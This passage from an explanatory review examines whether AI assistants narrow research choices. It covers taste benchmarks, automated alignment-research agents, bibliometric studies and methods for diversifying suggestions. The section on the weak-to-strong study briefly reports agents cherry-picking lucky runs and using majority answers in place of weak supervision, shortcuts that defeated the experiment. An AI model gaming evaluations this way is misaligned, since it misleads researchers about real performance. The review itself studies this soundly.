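This kind of test could distinguish judgment from conformity better than a choice between projects can. Suppose a text claims that interpretability is the most promising agenda, and the objection is that current tools miss too much of what a model is doing. Ruth could think the objection is strong and still accept the claim. An assistant that conforms to the consensus would tend to underrate the objection because it challenges a popular view.

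LMCA makes up 60 percent of the overall index. The rest is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. As of August 10, 2026, Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Even with perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench, it would need at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6, so its ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.56 or higher.

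The same model did no better than chance, or not much better, at predicting which projects alignment researchers would prefer. Part of the difference probably comes from how much the experts agreed with one another. Cooper and colleagues found that people who rated the same arguments agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people, whereas TASTE's researchers disagreed about most proposals. Choosing a project also requires predicting how the work will turn out, which a rater doesn't need to do to judge whether an objection is sound.

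LMCA's answer key also depends on a few people's judgments. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers independently rated some of them, including about 50 that four to six people rated and then discussed for seven or eight hours in total. This makes the key less likely to reflect one person's opinions, but it could still reflect opinions the whole group shares.

ACCoRD doesn't depend on expert opinion in this way. Among other things, it checks that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. But consistency doesn't rule out conformity, because an assistant could be perfectly consistent and still always favor interpretability.

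An overall score can't show whether a model's mistakes favour the majority view. A researcher with access to LMCA could test this by polling experts on the 560 positions, then checking whether models underrate objections to popular positions more than objections to unpopular ones.

### A test with one project from each agenda

No model in these experiments was asked to choose between interpretability and scalable oversight. TASTE comes closest, but its source proposals came from scalable oversight, control and model organisms, so it can't measure whether models favour interpretability.

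The method would need only a few changes. An experimenter could write pairs of projects, one from each agenda, and have supporters of both agendas rate them. The experimenter would keep the pairs that both groups considered about equally good, then ask models which project in each pair is better, showing each pair in both orders. A model that chose the interpretability project much more than half the time would have a preference that the projects' quality didn't explain.

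Ninety-two pairs would be too few to detect a modest lean. If a model's true rate were 60 percent, the experimenter would need about 200 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from an even split. Adding users who state a preference, as in the crossed design, would show how much of any lean came from sycophancy.

### Nine agents on one oversight problem

Agents that run their own experiments also show preferences between methods in what they choose to try. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem from scalable oversight. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings and code.

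The problem is a small version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model with half a billion parameters labels which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it makes many mistakes. The agents have to use those labels to train a stronger model with 4 billion parameters, without seeing the correct ones. Their score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

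$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy with the agents' method, and $c$ is the strong model's accuracy with correct labels. If $w$ is 60 percent and $c$ is 80 percent, a method that brings $s$ to 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents could invent new methods while the people were adapting old ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, and they sometimes used this to pick out lucky runs.

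Wen and colleagues compared two teams. In the directed team, each agent started with a different broad research direction. In the undirected team, the agents chose for themselves. Claude sorted every idea into one of 11 families of methods, and the researchers measured the variety within each team using Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, it is 0.9, and if all nine work on the same family, it is zero.

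The undirected team quickly concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed team kept using varied approaches, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. An agent assigned a seemingly unpromising direction can therefore get useful results from it, even if it might not have chosen that direction itself.

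However, each condition had only one team, and the nine agents read one another's results, so they cannot be counted as nine independent trials. The experiment also had no comparable human team. Nine human researchers who shared a forum and could see one another's scores might also converge on the leading method.

### Literature, score or shared model

The undirected agents might have favored self-training because it is common in the literature, because it scored well, or because all nine agents were copies of one model.

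The score can't be the whole explanation. In preliminary trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any agent had tested them, and the pool was heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it.

The directed agents ran on the same model with the same scoring and kept to different approaches, so sharing a model doesn't force agents to converge. A shared model could still lead every undirected agent to the same first choice. The agents also had working code for several existing methods, so they may have started with whatever was easiest to modify. Repeating the experiment with models from different companies would only partly test the effect of sharing a model, because those models often give similar answers.

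A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides more evidence that the literature matters. Agents worked on ten problems in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. For each problem, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the survey, proposed methods, trained a model with each method and built on those that scored well.

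Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. Of those for power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each problem.

The dominant method differed between problems, which supports their explanation. If the agents were just following their shared model's favorite method, that method should have dominated on every problem. But a method can also dominate because it suits a particular problem. On two of the ten problems, the agents switched methods when another began to score better, so they didn't follow the literature regardless of results.

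It is also unclear whether people would have been more original. The agents had just read a survey of established methods, and a human team might have made the same choice after reading it. Chen and colleagues had a model judge score novelty. The agents' winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, while ideas from experienced human researchers scored 36 and 41. The agents' methods were very similar to one another, but on this measure the best of them were no closer to existing work than the human ideas.

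Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. They started one run from each idea and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents in one team different human ideas didn't help either.

The earlier benefit of assigned directions might have been luck, since it came from a single pair of teams. Differences between the studies could also explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues gave their agents specific ideas instead of broad directions and let them drop an idea after a fair try. Every run also began with a literature survey, which may have provided useful starting points whether or not a person suggested one.

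In the later study, the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising, so narrowing did not visibly lower benchmark performance. It could still harm the field, because if every developer used the same method to reduce sycophancy, a flaw that the benchmarks missed would affect all of their models. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of correlated error.

### What happened outside the test

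Wen and colleagues tried two of their agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems. The highest-scoring method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They then applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't extract the model's own preferences well enough for the method to use, but also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

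The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could label answers without using the weak model's supervision. The majority answer was good evidence, but relying on it defeated the purpose of the experiment.

The results of Chen and colleagues held up better, as their agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data brought the model's score in an automated alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

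Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs good taste if agents can try enough different ideas and keep the ones that work. Their doubt is plausible for the problem they studied, where a training run took less than two hours, so a bad idea wasted little time. Trying many ideas helps less with Ruth and Daniel's question, because they have to choose an agenda before the results are in, and the models in TASTE performed close to chance on that kind of choice.

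Agents may also change the balance between agendas for reasons unrelated to popularity. The agents in the oversight experiment cost about $22 an hour, so 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, would cost $44,000. The shallow review estimates that 2 to 20 people work on weak-to-strong supervision. A funder could add a lot of effort to that small agenda cheaply, though an agent's hour may be worth less than a researcher's. The same money would do much less for an agenda that has no reliable way to score progress.

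## What published papers show about narrowing

The experiments described so far tested assistants under controlled conditions. If assistants are also narrowing science as a whole, the effect should eventually appear in published papers. Several groups have looked for it in collections of millions of papers and disagree about whether it is there.

### AI as a laboratory tool

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from a comparison of papers that use AI with papers that don't. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics to focus on scientists who apply AI, not those who develop it.

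The researchers trained BERT, an older language model that can classify text, to detect AI use from a paper's title and abstract. Its labels matched experts' labels well, with an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and misses lower the score. It detected AI use in 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

Most of the AI use in the study is machine learning as a research tool, and much of it predates chatbots. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which can look for tumors in medical scans. Tools like these analyze data for a question a scientist has already chosen and don't advise on which question to study.

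To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned papers into embeddings and repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each discipline. For each group they found the central point $c$ and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

$$\max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

where $p_i$ is the embedding of paper $i$. This distance was typically 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine the maximum, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated.

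Embeddings capture some of a paper's method as well as its topic. Papers that all describe AI methods would therefore have somewhat similar embeddings even if they covered as wide a range of problems as other papers. Comparing them with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

Hao and colleagues say AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but they compared two groups of papers, not science with and without AI. If the AI papers are extra work that scientists did in addition to what they would have done anyway, science as a whole covers as many topics as before. It narrows only if people leave other topics to write the AI papers.

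Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar concentration in a much larger set, 227 million works from 46 fields. They used a language model to separate papers that used AI as a method from papers that only mentioned it. The papers that used it were concentrated in a few topics closely tied to computer science. Castro-Torres and colleagues treat literature search with a chatbot as a separate, shallow use that probably has little effect on what scientists discover. Their result is therefore also mainly about AI as a tool for collecting and analyzing data.

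### Fewer links between follow-on papers

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite each other less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. If $n$ later papers cite the original, they form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and "engagement" is the share of those pairs in which one paper cites the other. Ten later papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give an engagement of 20 percent. Engagement was 22 percent lower for AI papers, which would mean about seven citations instead of nine.

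They interpret this as crowding, in which many researchers build on the same famous paper without reading one another, and some duplicate one another's work. But the papers that cited an AI paper also covered 3.46 percent more ground than those that cited other papers. Researchers from different subfields have less reason to cite one another, so the low engagement could partly reflect that breadth.

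### Why AI work gathers around data

Hao and colleagues favor the explanation that AI work moves towards problems with plenty of data. They sorted papers into 1,883 topics and estimated how much data each topic had from how often its papers used words such as "dataset". Topics with more data tended to have a larger share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 in the era of early machine learning, 0.36 in the deep learning era and 0.43 from 2023.

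Abundant data probably doesn't fully explain the narrowing. When topics were split into ten tiers by how much data they had, AI papers still covered a narrower range than other papers within each tier.

Their test of whether AI favors high-impact topics is more relevant to consensus conformity. They compared each topic's share of AI papers with the average number of citations its non-AI papers received, and found almost no correlation (below 0.1). Funding priorities didn't predict AI use either. Citations per paper don't measure how many people work on a topic, so this doesn't rule out a preference for crowded areas. But it suggests that scientists used AI on problems where it would work, whether or not those problems were already prominent.

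Career incentives could also draw scientists toward problems that suit AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the scientists who take up AI and those who don't. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar records in their first three years, those who adopted AI in the third year had only 24 percent more citations and 10 percent more papers by the tenth. Even this smaller advantage might persuade a young scientist to choose a problem that suits AI, without any advice from an assistant.

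### Null claims after ChatGPT

Besides their experiment on hypotheses, Bao and colleagues analyzed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to look for changes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They ran their classifier for null claims on every sentence of each abstract and counted the papers whose abstracts contained none. On average, these made up 74 percent of papers in medicine and 77 percent in social science.

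The share had been falling before ChatGPT, perhaps because of reforms such as preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans before they collect data. After ChatGPT's release, it rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where AI use is more common. This fits the laboratory finding that models rarely propose null hypotheses.

The rise could also come from a change in how people write abstracts. The classifier relies on word patterns, so it may miss a null result if scientists ask a model to polish the abstract and the model rewords that result. The model may also cut the null result to make room for a more exciting finding. In either case, the paper itself would still report the result. Running the classifier on full papers would help distinguish a change in what scientists find from a change in what they put in abstracts.

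Bao and colleagues also tracked each field's average distance from its central point, a measure less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. In medicine, this average grew after ChatGPT's release and then shrank. Both fields' centers also moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before, especially in medicine. A moving center isn't evidence of narrowing, because a field can replace its topics with equally varied ones. Medicine had also just turned to COVID-19 and was turning away again, which could have affected both measures.

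### A simulation of missing null results

To explore what a loss of null results might do, Bao and colleagues simulated a field that pools many studies of many questions. Study $i$ of question $j$ reports an estimate

$$\hat{\theta}_{ij} = \theta_j + B_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the true effect, $B_j$ is a bias that all the studies of that question share, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the study's own error, which can be correlated with other studies' errors. Greater use of AI produces more studies, so the uncorrelated errors average out better. It also increases the shared bias, the correlation between errors and the chance that a null result goes unpublished.

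Missing null results distort estimates of small effects most. Suppose the true effect of a treatment is 1 point, and five studies estimate it at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average is correct. If the two studies that found no benefit go unpublished, the other three average 2, double the true effect, and agree more closely than the full set did. If the true effect were 10 points and the estimates ran from 8 to 12, all five would be published and their average would be correct.

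The simulated field's "net knowledge", defined as 1 minus the average squared error of its pooled estimates, was 0.76 when AI didn't suppress null results and 0.47 when it did. The best level of AI use was lower in mature fields, which already have many studies and gain little from more.

Bao and colleagues call the simulation an existence proof. It shows that these harms could outweigh the benefit of faster research, but it assumes the harms occur. The size of the loss depends on how strongly AI suppresses null results, which can't yet be estimated from the data on abstracts.

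### Trends that began before 2022

A rise or fall after 2022 is hard to interpret without knowing the field's earlier trend. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends from before 2023 had continued, with few detectable breaks.

Vocabulary did change after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged, including "underscore", and 199 declined, including "good". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then dropped. But these words are a small part of scientific vocabulary, and "underscore" can become more common without any change in the topics of papers.

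To compare topics, Bekkerman and colleagues looked at the scientific terms in random pairs of papers from the same discipline and year. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. Most pairs share very few terms, so the averages are close to 1 and change slowly. A negative number in the table means papers became more alike.

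| Discipline | Yearly change in distance up to 2022 | Yearly change after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −0.0019 | −0.0011 |
| Mathematics | −0.0002 | +0.0003 |
| Physics | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| Health sciences | −0.0002 | −0.0007 |
| Life sciences | −0.0002 | −0.0005 |

When Bekkerman and colleagues compared all the words in each paper instead of scientific terms, the rate of convergence in both the health sciences and the life sciences more than quadrupled after 2022. They traced much of this increase to journals printing more boilerplate about licenses, data availability and authors' contributions. The table shows the results after they removed 105 such phrases from papers in these two disciplines, which eliminated most of the decline there.

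The filter may also have hidden some real convergence, because its phrases included "statistical analysis" and "study design". The remaining decline in the health sciences is hard to interpret. One test favored a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one, but the evidence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues left out 2025. When they moved the breakpoint to 2023, the speedup was statistically significant. They attribute this to publication delays in biomedicine, but an effect of language models would look the same. They acknowledge that with only three years of data after 2022, they can limit how much the decline might have sped up but can't rule out that it did.

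A modest effect could easily go unnoticed across a whole field. Suppose assistants influenced a fifth of papers and made any two of those papers 5 percent closer. Only 4 percent of random pairs would consist of two influenced papers, so the average distance would fall by 0.2 percent, or about 0.002. By 2025, the data were still consistent with an extra decline of up to 0.003 in the health sciences and 0.004 in the life sciences.

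Computer science, the discipline closest to alignment research, had the largest decline in diversity, but the decline began well before ChatGPT's release and has slowed slightly since. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to the field's concentration on deep learning and generative AI. "Interpretability" wasn't among the 1,000 most common terms in computer science papers in 2015, but it ranked 172nd by 2025. The word covers more than Ruth's agenda, but its rise shows how quickly a field's priorities can change while many other factors are also influencing it.

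### What people who use language models cite

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025, follows individual researchers through 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The research team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in wording to detect later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. The team counted researchers as adopters from their first preprint with such an abstract, and compared their work before and after that point with the work of similar researchers who hadn't adopted.

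Besides citing younger work, adopters became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, though the effect wasn't statistically significant in one of the three preprint collections. The works they cited had 2.34 percent lower citation impact. This is evidence against the fear that language models will concentrate attention on famous papers, and it differs from the results of experiments in which models, rather than people, chose the references.

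The difference in citation impact is small, and part of it may arise because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The team also measured diversity by the type, age and prominence of the cited works, not by their topics or conclusions. If Ruth replaced a famous interpretability paper with a recent, little-known one, her references would look more diverse on these measures but still support the same agenda.

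The evidence on reading is better at showing cause and effect, because researchers didn't choose when Microsoft would release Bing Chat. After the release, visitors from Bing opened books on a large preprint site at a 26.3 percent higher rate, relative to the change among visitors from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. This is fairly good evidence that AI search changed what people read, though the data don't identify which Bing visitors used the chatbot.

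### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest.

| Study | How it identifies AI use | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods in titles or abstracts | Range of topics and links between follow-on papers | AI papers and other papers |
| Bao and colleagues | AI in titles or abstracts, totaled by field | Null claims and spread of ideas | Before and after ChatGPT |
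| Bekkerman and colleagues | Doesn't identify individual use | Differences in terms between papers, among other trends | Trends up to 2022 and afterwards |
| *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* | Model-like wording in abstracts | Type, age and citations of references | Adopters and similar researchers |

Hao and colleagues would classify a biologist who counts cells with a neural network but writes every word herself as an AI user, while the preprint study probably would not. If her colleague asks a chatbot for a project and lets it polish his abstract, the preprint study would probably classify him as an AI user, but Hao and colleagues would not. If he takes the chatbot's project but writes his own abstract, neither study counts him, although his kind of AI use is the most relevant to Daniel.

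The choice of measure matters just as much. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analyzed more than a million publications and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. They define creativity as a combination of novelty and citations, so AI papers score higher partly because they are highly cited. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best on unusual combinations of earlier knowledge, but a chemistry paper might score well on this measure simply because it draws on machine learning. Thousands of papers could each combine two distant fields and still resemble one another, so this result is compatible with a narrower range of topics overall.

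The studies also cover different fields. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, Bao and colleagues covered only medicine and social science, and the preprint study left core AI subfields out of its main comparison of how much researchers published. Alignment research is therefore largely missing from the studies most often cited for or against narrowing. Bekkerman and colleagues cover it as part of computer science but report no separate results for it.

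The papers conflict most directly over medicine, where Bao and colleagues found a contraction and Bekkerman and colleagues found mostly boilerplate. The boilerplate doesn't rule out a real contraction, because the embeddings that Bao and colleagues used normally come from titles and abstracts, which contain little licensing text. However, the longer trends and the disruption of COVID-19 are good reasons not to attribute the contraction to language models yet. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) cautions about a similar difficulty in other work, where changes in wording are hard to separate from changes in the mix of papers even after sorting abstracts by topic.

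### From advice to publication

None of these studies can show whether an assistant's advice caused a researcher's choice of topic, because they don't record what anyone asked an assistant, what it recommended or what the researcher would otherwise have done. Some also don't record who used an assistant. For this reason, *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), which covers 13,847 articles, acknowledges that it can't establish that language models caused a change in novelty.

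The mix of topics in a field's papers can shift even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose 60 researchers work on interpretability and 40 on scalable oversight, and each writes one paper a year. Half of the interpretability researchers start writing with a language model and publish 50 percent more, but nobody in the other group does. Interpretability then has 75 papers a year to scalable oversight's 40, and its share rises from 60 to 65 percent. A 50 percent increase in output is realistic, since adopters in the preprint study published 36 to 60 percent more, depending on the collection. If assistants then learn from those papers, the shift could add to the feedback loop that widens a popular agenda's lead.

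Publication also takes time, so a project that someone chose with an assistant's help in 2024 might not appear in a journal until 2026, after all these collections end. The preprint study stops in June 2024, before reasoning models and research agents came into wide use. Finding little change by 2025 is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of today's assistants.

Grant proposals are written closer to the time when researchers choose a project. Ding and colleagues cite research that found AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were less distinct from earlier research and more likely to win funding. But applicants may have used AI only to describe a project they had already chosen, and those with conventional projects may have been more willing to use it.

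An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers about to choose a project would first write down their plans. A random half would get an assistant's advice on what to study, and the rest would use the same assistant only for writing and coding. Comparing the projects the two groups eventually started would show how far the advice itself moved people towards the popular agenda.

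## Tests of ways to widen what assistants suggest

If an assistant keeps recommending the majority's agenda, the easiest remedy is for Daniel to change his question, asking for something unconventional or for several projects instead of one. Developers could also change how they train the assistant. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, though mostly on stories, product ideas and simple lists.

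### Asking for unusual ideas

Carichon and colleagues built IDEAFix to measure how the wording of a request affects a model's ideas. They wrote 81 design briefs, on subjects ranging from irrigation systems to promoting diversity at a university, and varied each by adding adjectives that were typical, unusual or surprising for its subject. They combined the briefs with 25 prompts. Two simply asked for creative solutions, most of the others took the model through an established creativity method, such as brainstorming or design thinking, and four were specific to language models. One approach had the model sort its first ideas into categories and then look for ideas outside them.

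An idea's novelty score was its distance from the ideas the plain prompts produced. The method-based prompts all scored higher than the plain ones, but short prompts asking for "wild" or unconventional ideas tended to score higher than elaborate procedures.

The five models' ideas still stayed within a shared range and focused heavily on digital technology. Surprising adjectives even made the ideas less diverse as a group while making each one more novel, because ideas can all differ from what models usually write and still resemble one another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, therefore recommends measuring the whole pool of accepted proposals as well as scoring single ideas.

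Carichon and colleagues computed all their scores automatically and didn't judge whether the ideas were useful, so an absurd idea could score well.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, a user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model tends to give the most typical response to any request. A researcher who requests one project therefore tends to get the most typical project, but one who requests a set of projects with probabilities tends to get a typical set, which can include uncommon projects.

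In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems by a 70-billion-parameter open model throughout its post-training. After preference training, poems from direct requests retained 24 percent of the base model's diversity, compared with 67 percent for poems from verbalized sampling.

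Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of them in a plain list of up to 100 answers and 87 percent with probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

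Generating five answers to get more variety takes more time and computing than generating one, and Zhang and colleagues found that smaller models' answers sometimes got worse. *Creative Priming* (2026) also reports lower quality in a newer model, GPT-5.4, whose answers scored 85.2 with verbalized sampling and 89.7 with direct requests. Giving the model a different creative prompt before each request produced less variety but raised quality slightly, and combining the two methods gave the best balance.

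Assistants that search the literature may need a different approach. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from adding prompts for diversity alone to models that retrieve documents. A possible explanation is that the retrieved documents had already narrowed the range of answers.

Verbalized sampling is also a limited remedy for consensus conformity, because it is designed to restore the balance of answers in the pretraining text. At best it brings $\gamma$ back to 1. In the earlier example with three agendas, Daniel would then hear about all three, but interpretability would still get 60 percent of the answers because of the literature's own lean.

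He could go further and ask only for answers with a probability below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that lower thresholds gave more varied writing. A threshold of 35 percent would exclude interpretability in this example, but only because it is a common answer. The threshold can't separate neglected good ideas from ideas that researchers rejected for good reasons, because they can both be rare.

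The probabilities are also easy to misread. They estimate how often an answer would come up, so "60 percent" beside interpretability doesn't mean it has a 60 percent chance of success.

Daniel should still ask for the range of views in one request instead of asking the same question ten times. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that a model can describe a spread of answers accurately and yet give nearly the same answer each time someone asks for one.

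### Different ideas for different researchers

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant could avoid giving several researchers the same project. In a pilot, Claude Haiku read the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and suggested one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicate suggestions, all concerning uncertainty in clinical image analysis, which Xu and colleagues describe as a highly cited theme.

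Shuffling the suggestions among researchers would not have solved the problem, because they would have fit less well. A model scored how well each direction fit a researcher, based on whether the person could carry it out, engage critically with its literature and learn something from it. The average score was 0.765 for the intended researcher and 0.594 for the others. Almost all of the drop came from the first two criteria.

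That drop probably overstates the downside of variety. The researchers came from three areas, eight from each, so 16 of the 23 "other" researchers worked in a different area from the intended researcher. A specialist in video understanding would be a poor fit for a project on medical scans. Moving Daniel to a neighboring alignment agenda might cause a much smaller drop.

Xu and colleagues then built DivAlign, which chooses suggestions for a whole group. It writes a detailed profile of each researcher from their publications, generates five directions per person and scores their fit. It then fills the group's list one direction at a time, each time picking the remaining researcher and direction with the highest value of

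$$A - \lambda\rho$$

where $A$ is the fit, $\rho$ is the direction's similarity to the closest one already on the list, and $\lambda$ is the weight on avoiding repetition. They set $\lambda$ to 0.2. Suppose Daniel has one candidate with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7, and another with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4. Their values are 0.66 and 0.70, so DivAlign chooses the second, which fits him slightly less well but repeats less of what others will do.

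The main test used the profiles of 95 researchers in five areas of AI.

| How the system chose each direction | Average similarity to the nearest other direction | Average fit |
|---|---|---|
| One idea from a short profile | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| One idea from a detailed profile | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Best-fitting of five ideas | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Best of five, with the penalty for repetition | 0.608 | 0.773 |

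More information about each researcher improved the fit of the ideas but did not reduce repetition. Generating more candidates reduced it, and the penalty reduced it more, with almost no loss of fit. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to generate the ideas made them more repetitive, with or without the penalty.

The measure of fit is the weakest part of the evidence. Claude Haiku wrote the profiles, generated the main set of ideas and scored them, and the profiled researchers never rated the suggestions. Sixteen experienced AI researchers compared small sets of directions without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred DivAlign's sets more often than the short-profile ones for breadth, distinctness and quality, but they didn't judge fit.

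A system like this also needs access to everyone's suggestions, which separate chatbot conversations don't provide. It reduces homogenization, but not necessarily conformity to the consensus. If all five of Daniel's candidates are interpretability projects, the penalty can only affect which of those is chosen.

### Training for quality and variety together

Developers can reward variety during post-training, when models usually lose much of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with DARLING, a method they describe in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a classifier identifies which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

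The table compares DARLING with similar training that rewarded quality alone. It gives the number of distinct answers on a test of variety and the win rate on a general test of quality, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Before further training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
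| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Before further training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Variety and quality therefore don't have to conflict, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer finds better ones. On a set of hard prompts, though, the smaller model may have done worse with DARLING. Its win rate was 31.1 percent, compared with 33.9 percent with quality-only training, but the margins of error overlap.

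In one of their examples, a user wanted a single suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet. The larger model originally answered "Amazon" four times out of four. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, so the popular answer no longer appeared in the sample. That is harmless for wallets, but an assistant that stopped mentioning interpretability would mislead Daniel as badly as one that mentioned only interpretability.

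Multiplying the two scores also doesn't fully protect quality. Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which six recommend interpretability, one scalable oversight and one a poor idea. The good answers each have a quality of 0.8 and the poor one 0.3. Each interpretability answer differs from only two of the other seven, so its reward is about 0.23. The poor idea differs from all seven others, so its reward is 0.3.

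*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests MoDA, a method that trains one model to play several numbered roles and rewards each role for differing from the others. An answer gets no reward for variety if its quality score is below a minimum, which MoDA sets for each prompt using the original model's answers. In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training.

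The tests included benchmarks for scientific ideas as well as creative writing. Across four such benchmarks, one measure of diversity rose by 155.5 percent, and the average score on general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points. However, the model returns to its standard behavior when the prompt includes no role, so a researcher who asks an ordinary question may see little benefit. The threshold also depends on a reward model, which may place a good proposal for an unpopular agenda below the threshold if it has learned raters' preference for typical text.

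*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some layers of the post-trained model with those from the pretrained one. On questions with many correct answers, this increased variety while keeping precision high, and it combined well with verbalized sampling. Like verbalized sampling, the method recovers what the model learned in pretraining, including any slant in the pretraining text. Users of most commercial assistants can't make this kind of change themselves.

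### Using several models

Asking several models can lengthen a list of ideas even when their suggestions overlap. Suppose three models each suggest ten projects, and six appear on all three lists. If the rest are all different, the combined list has 18 projects. But the models' agreement on six of them is weak evidence that those six are good if the models learned from the same papers.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured the diversity of ideas for products that college students could buy for less than $50. The models' ideas were less diverse than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models increased diversity, as did having models reason step by step or giving them random personas or design constraints. The more effective techniques brought diversity almost to the human level.

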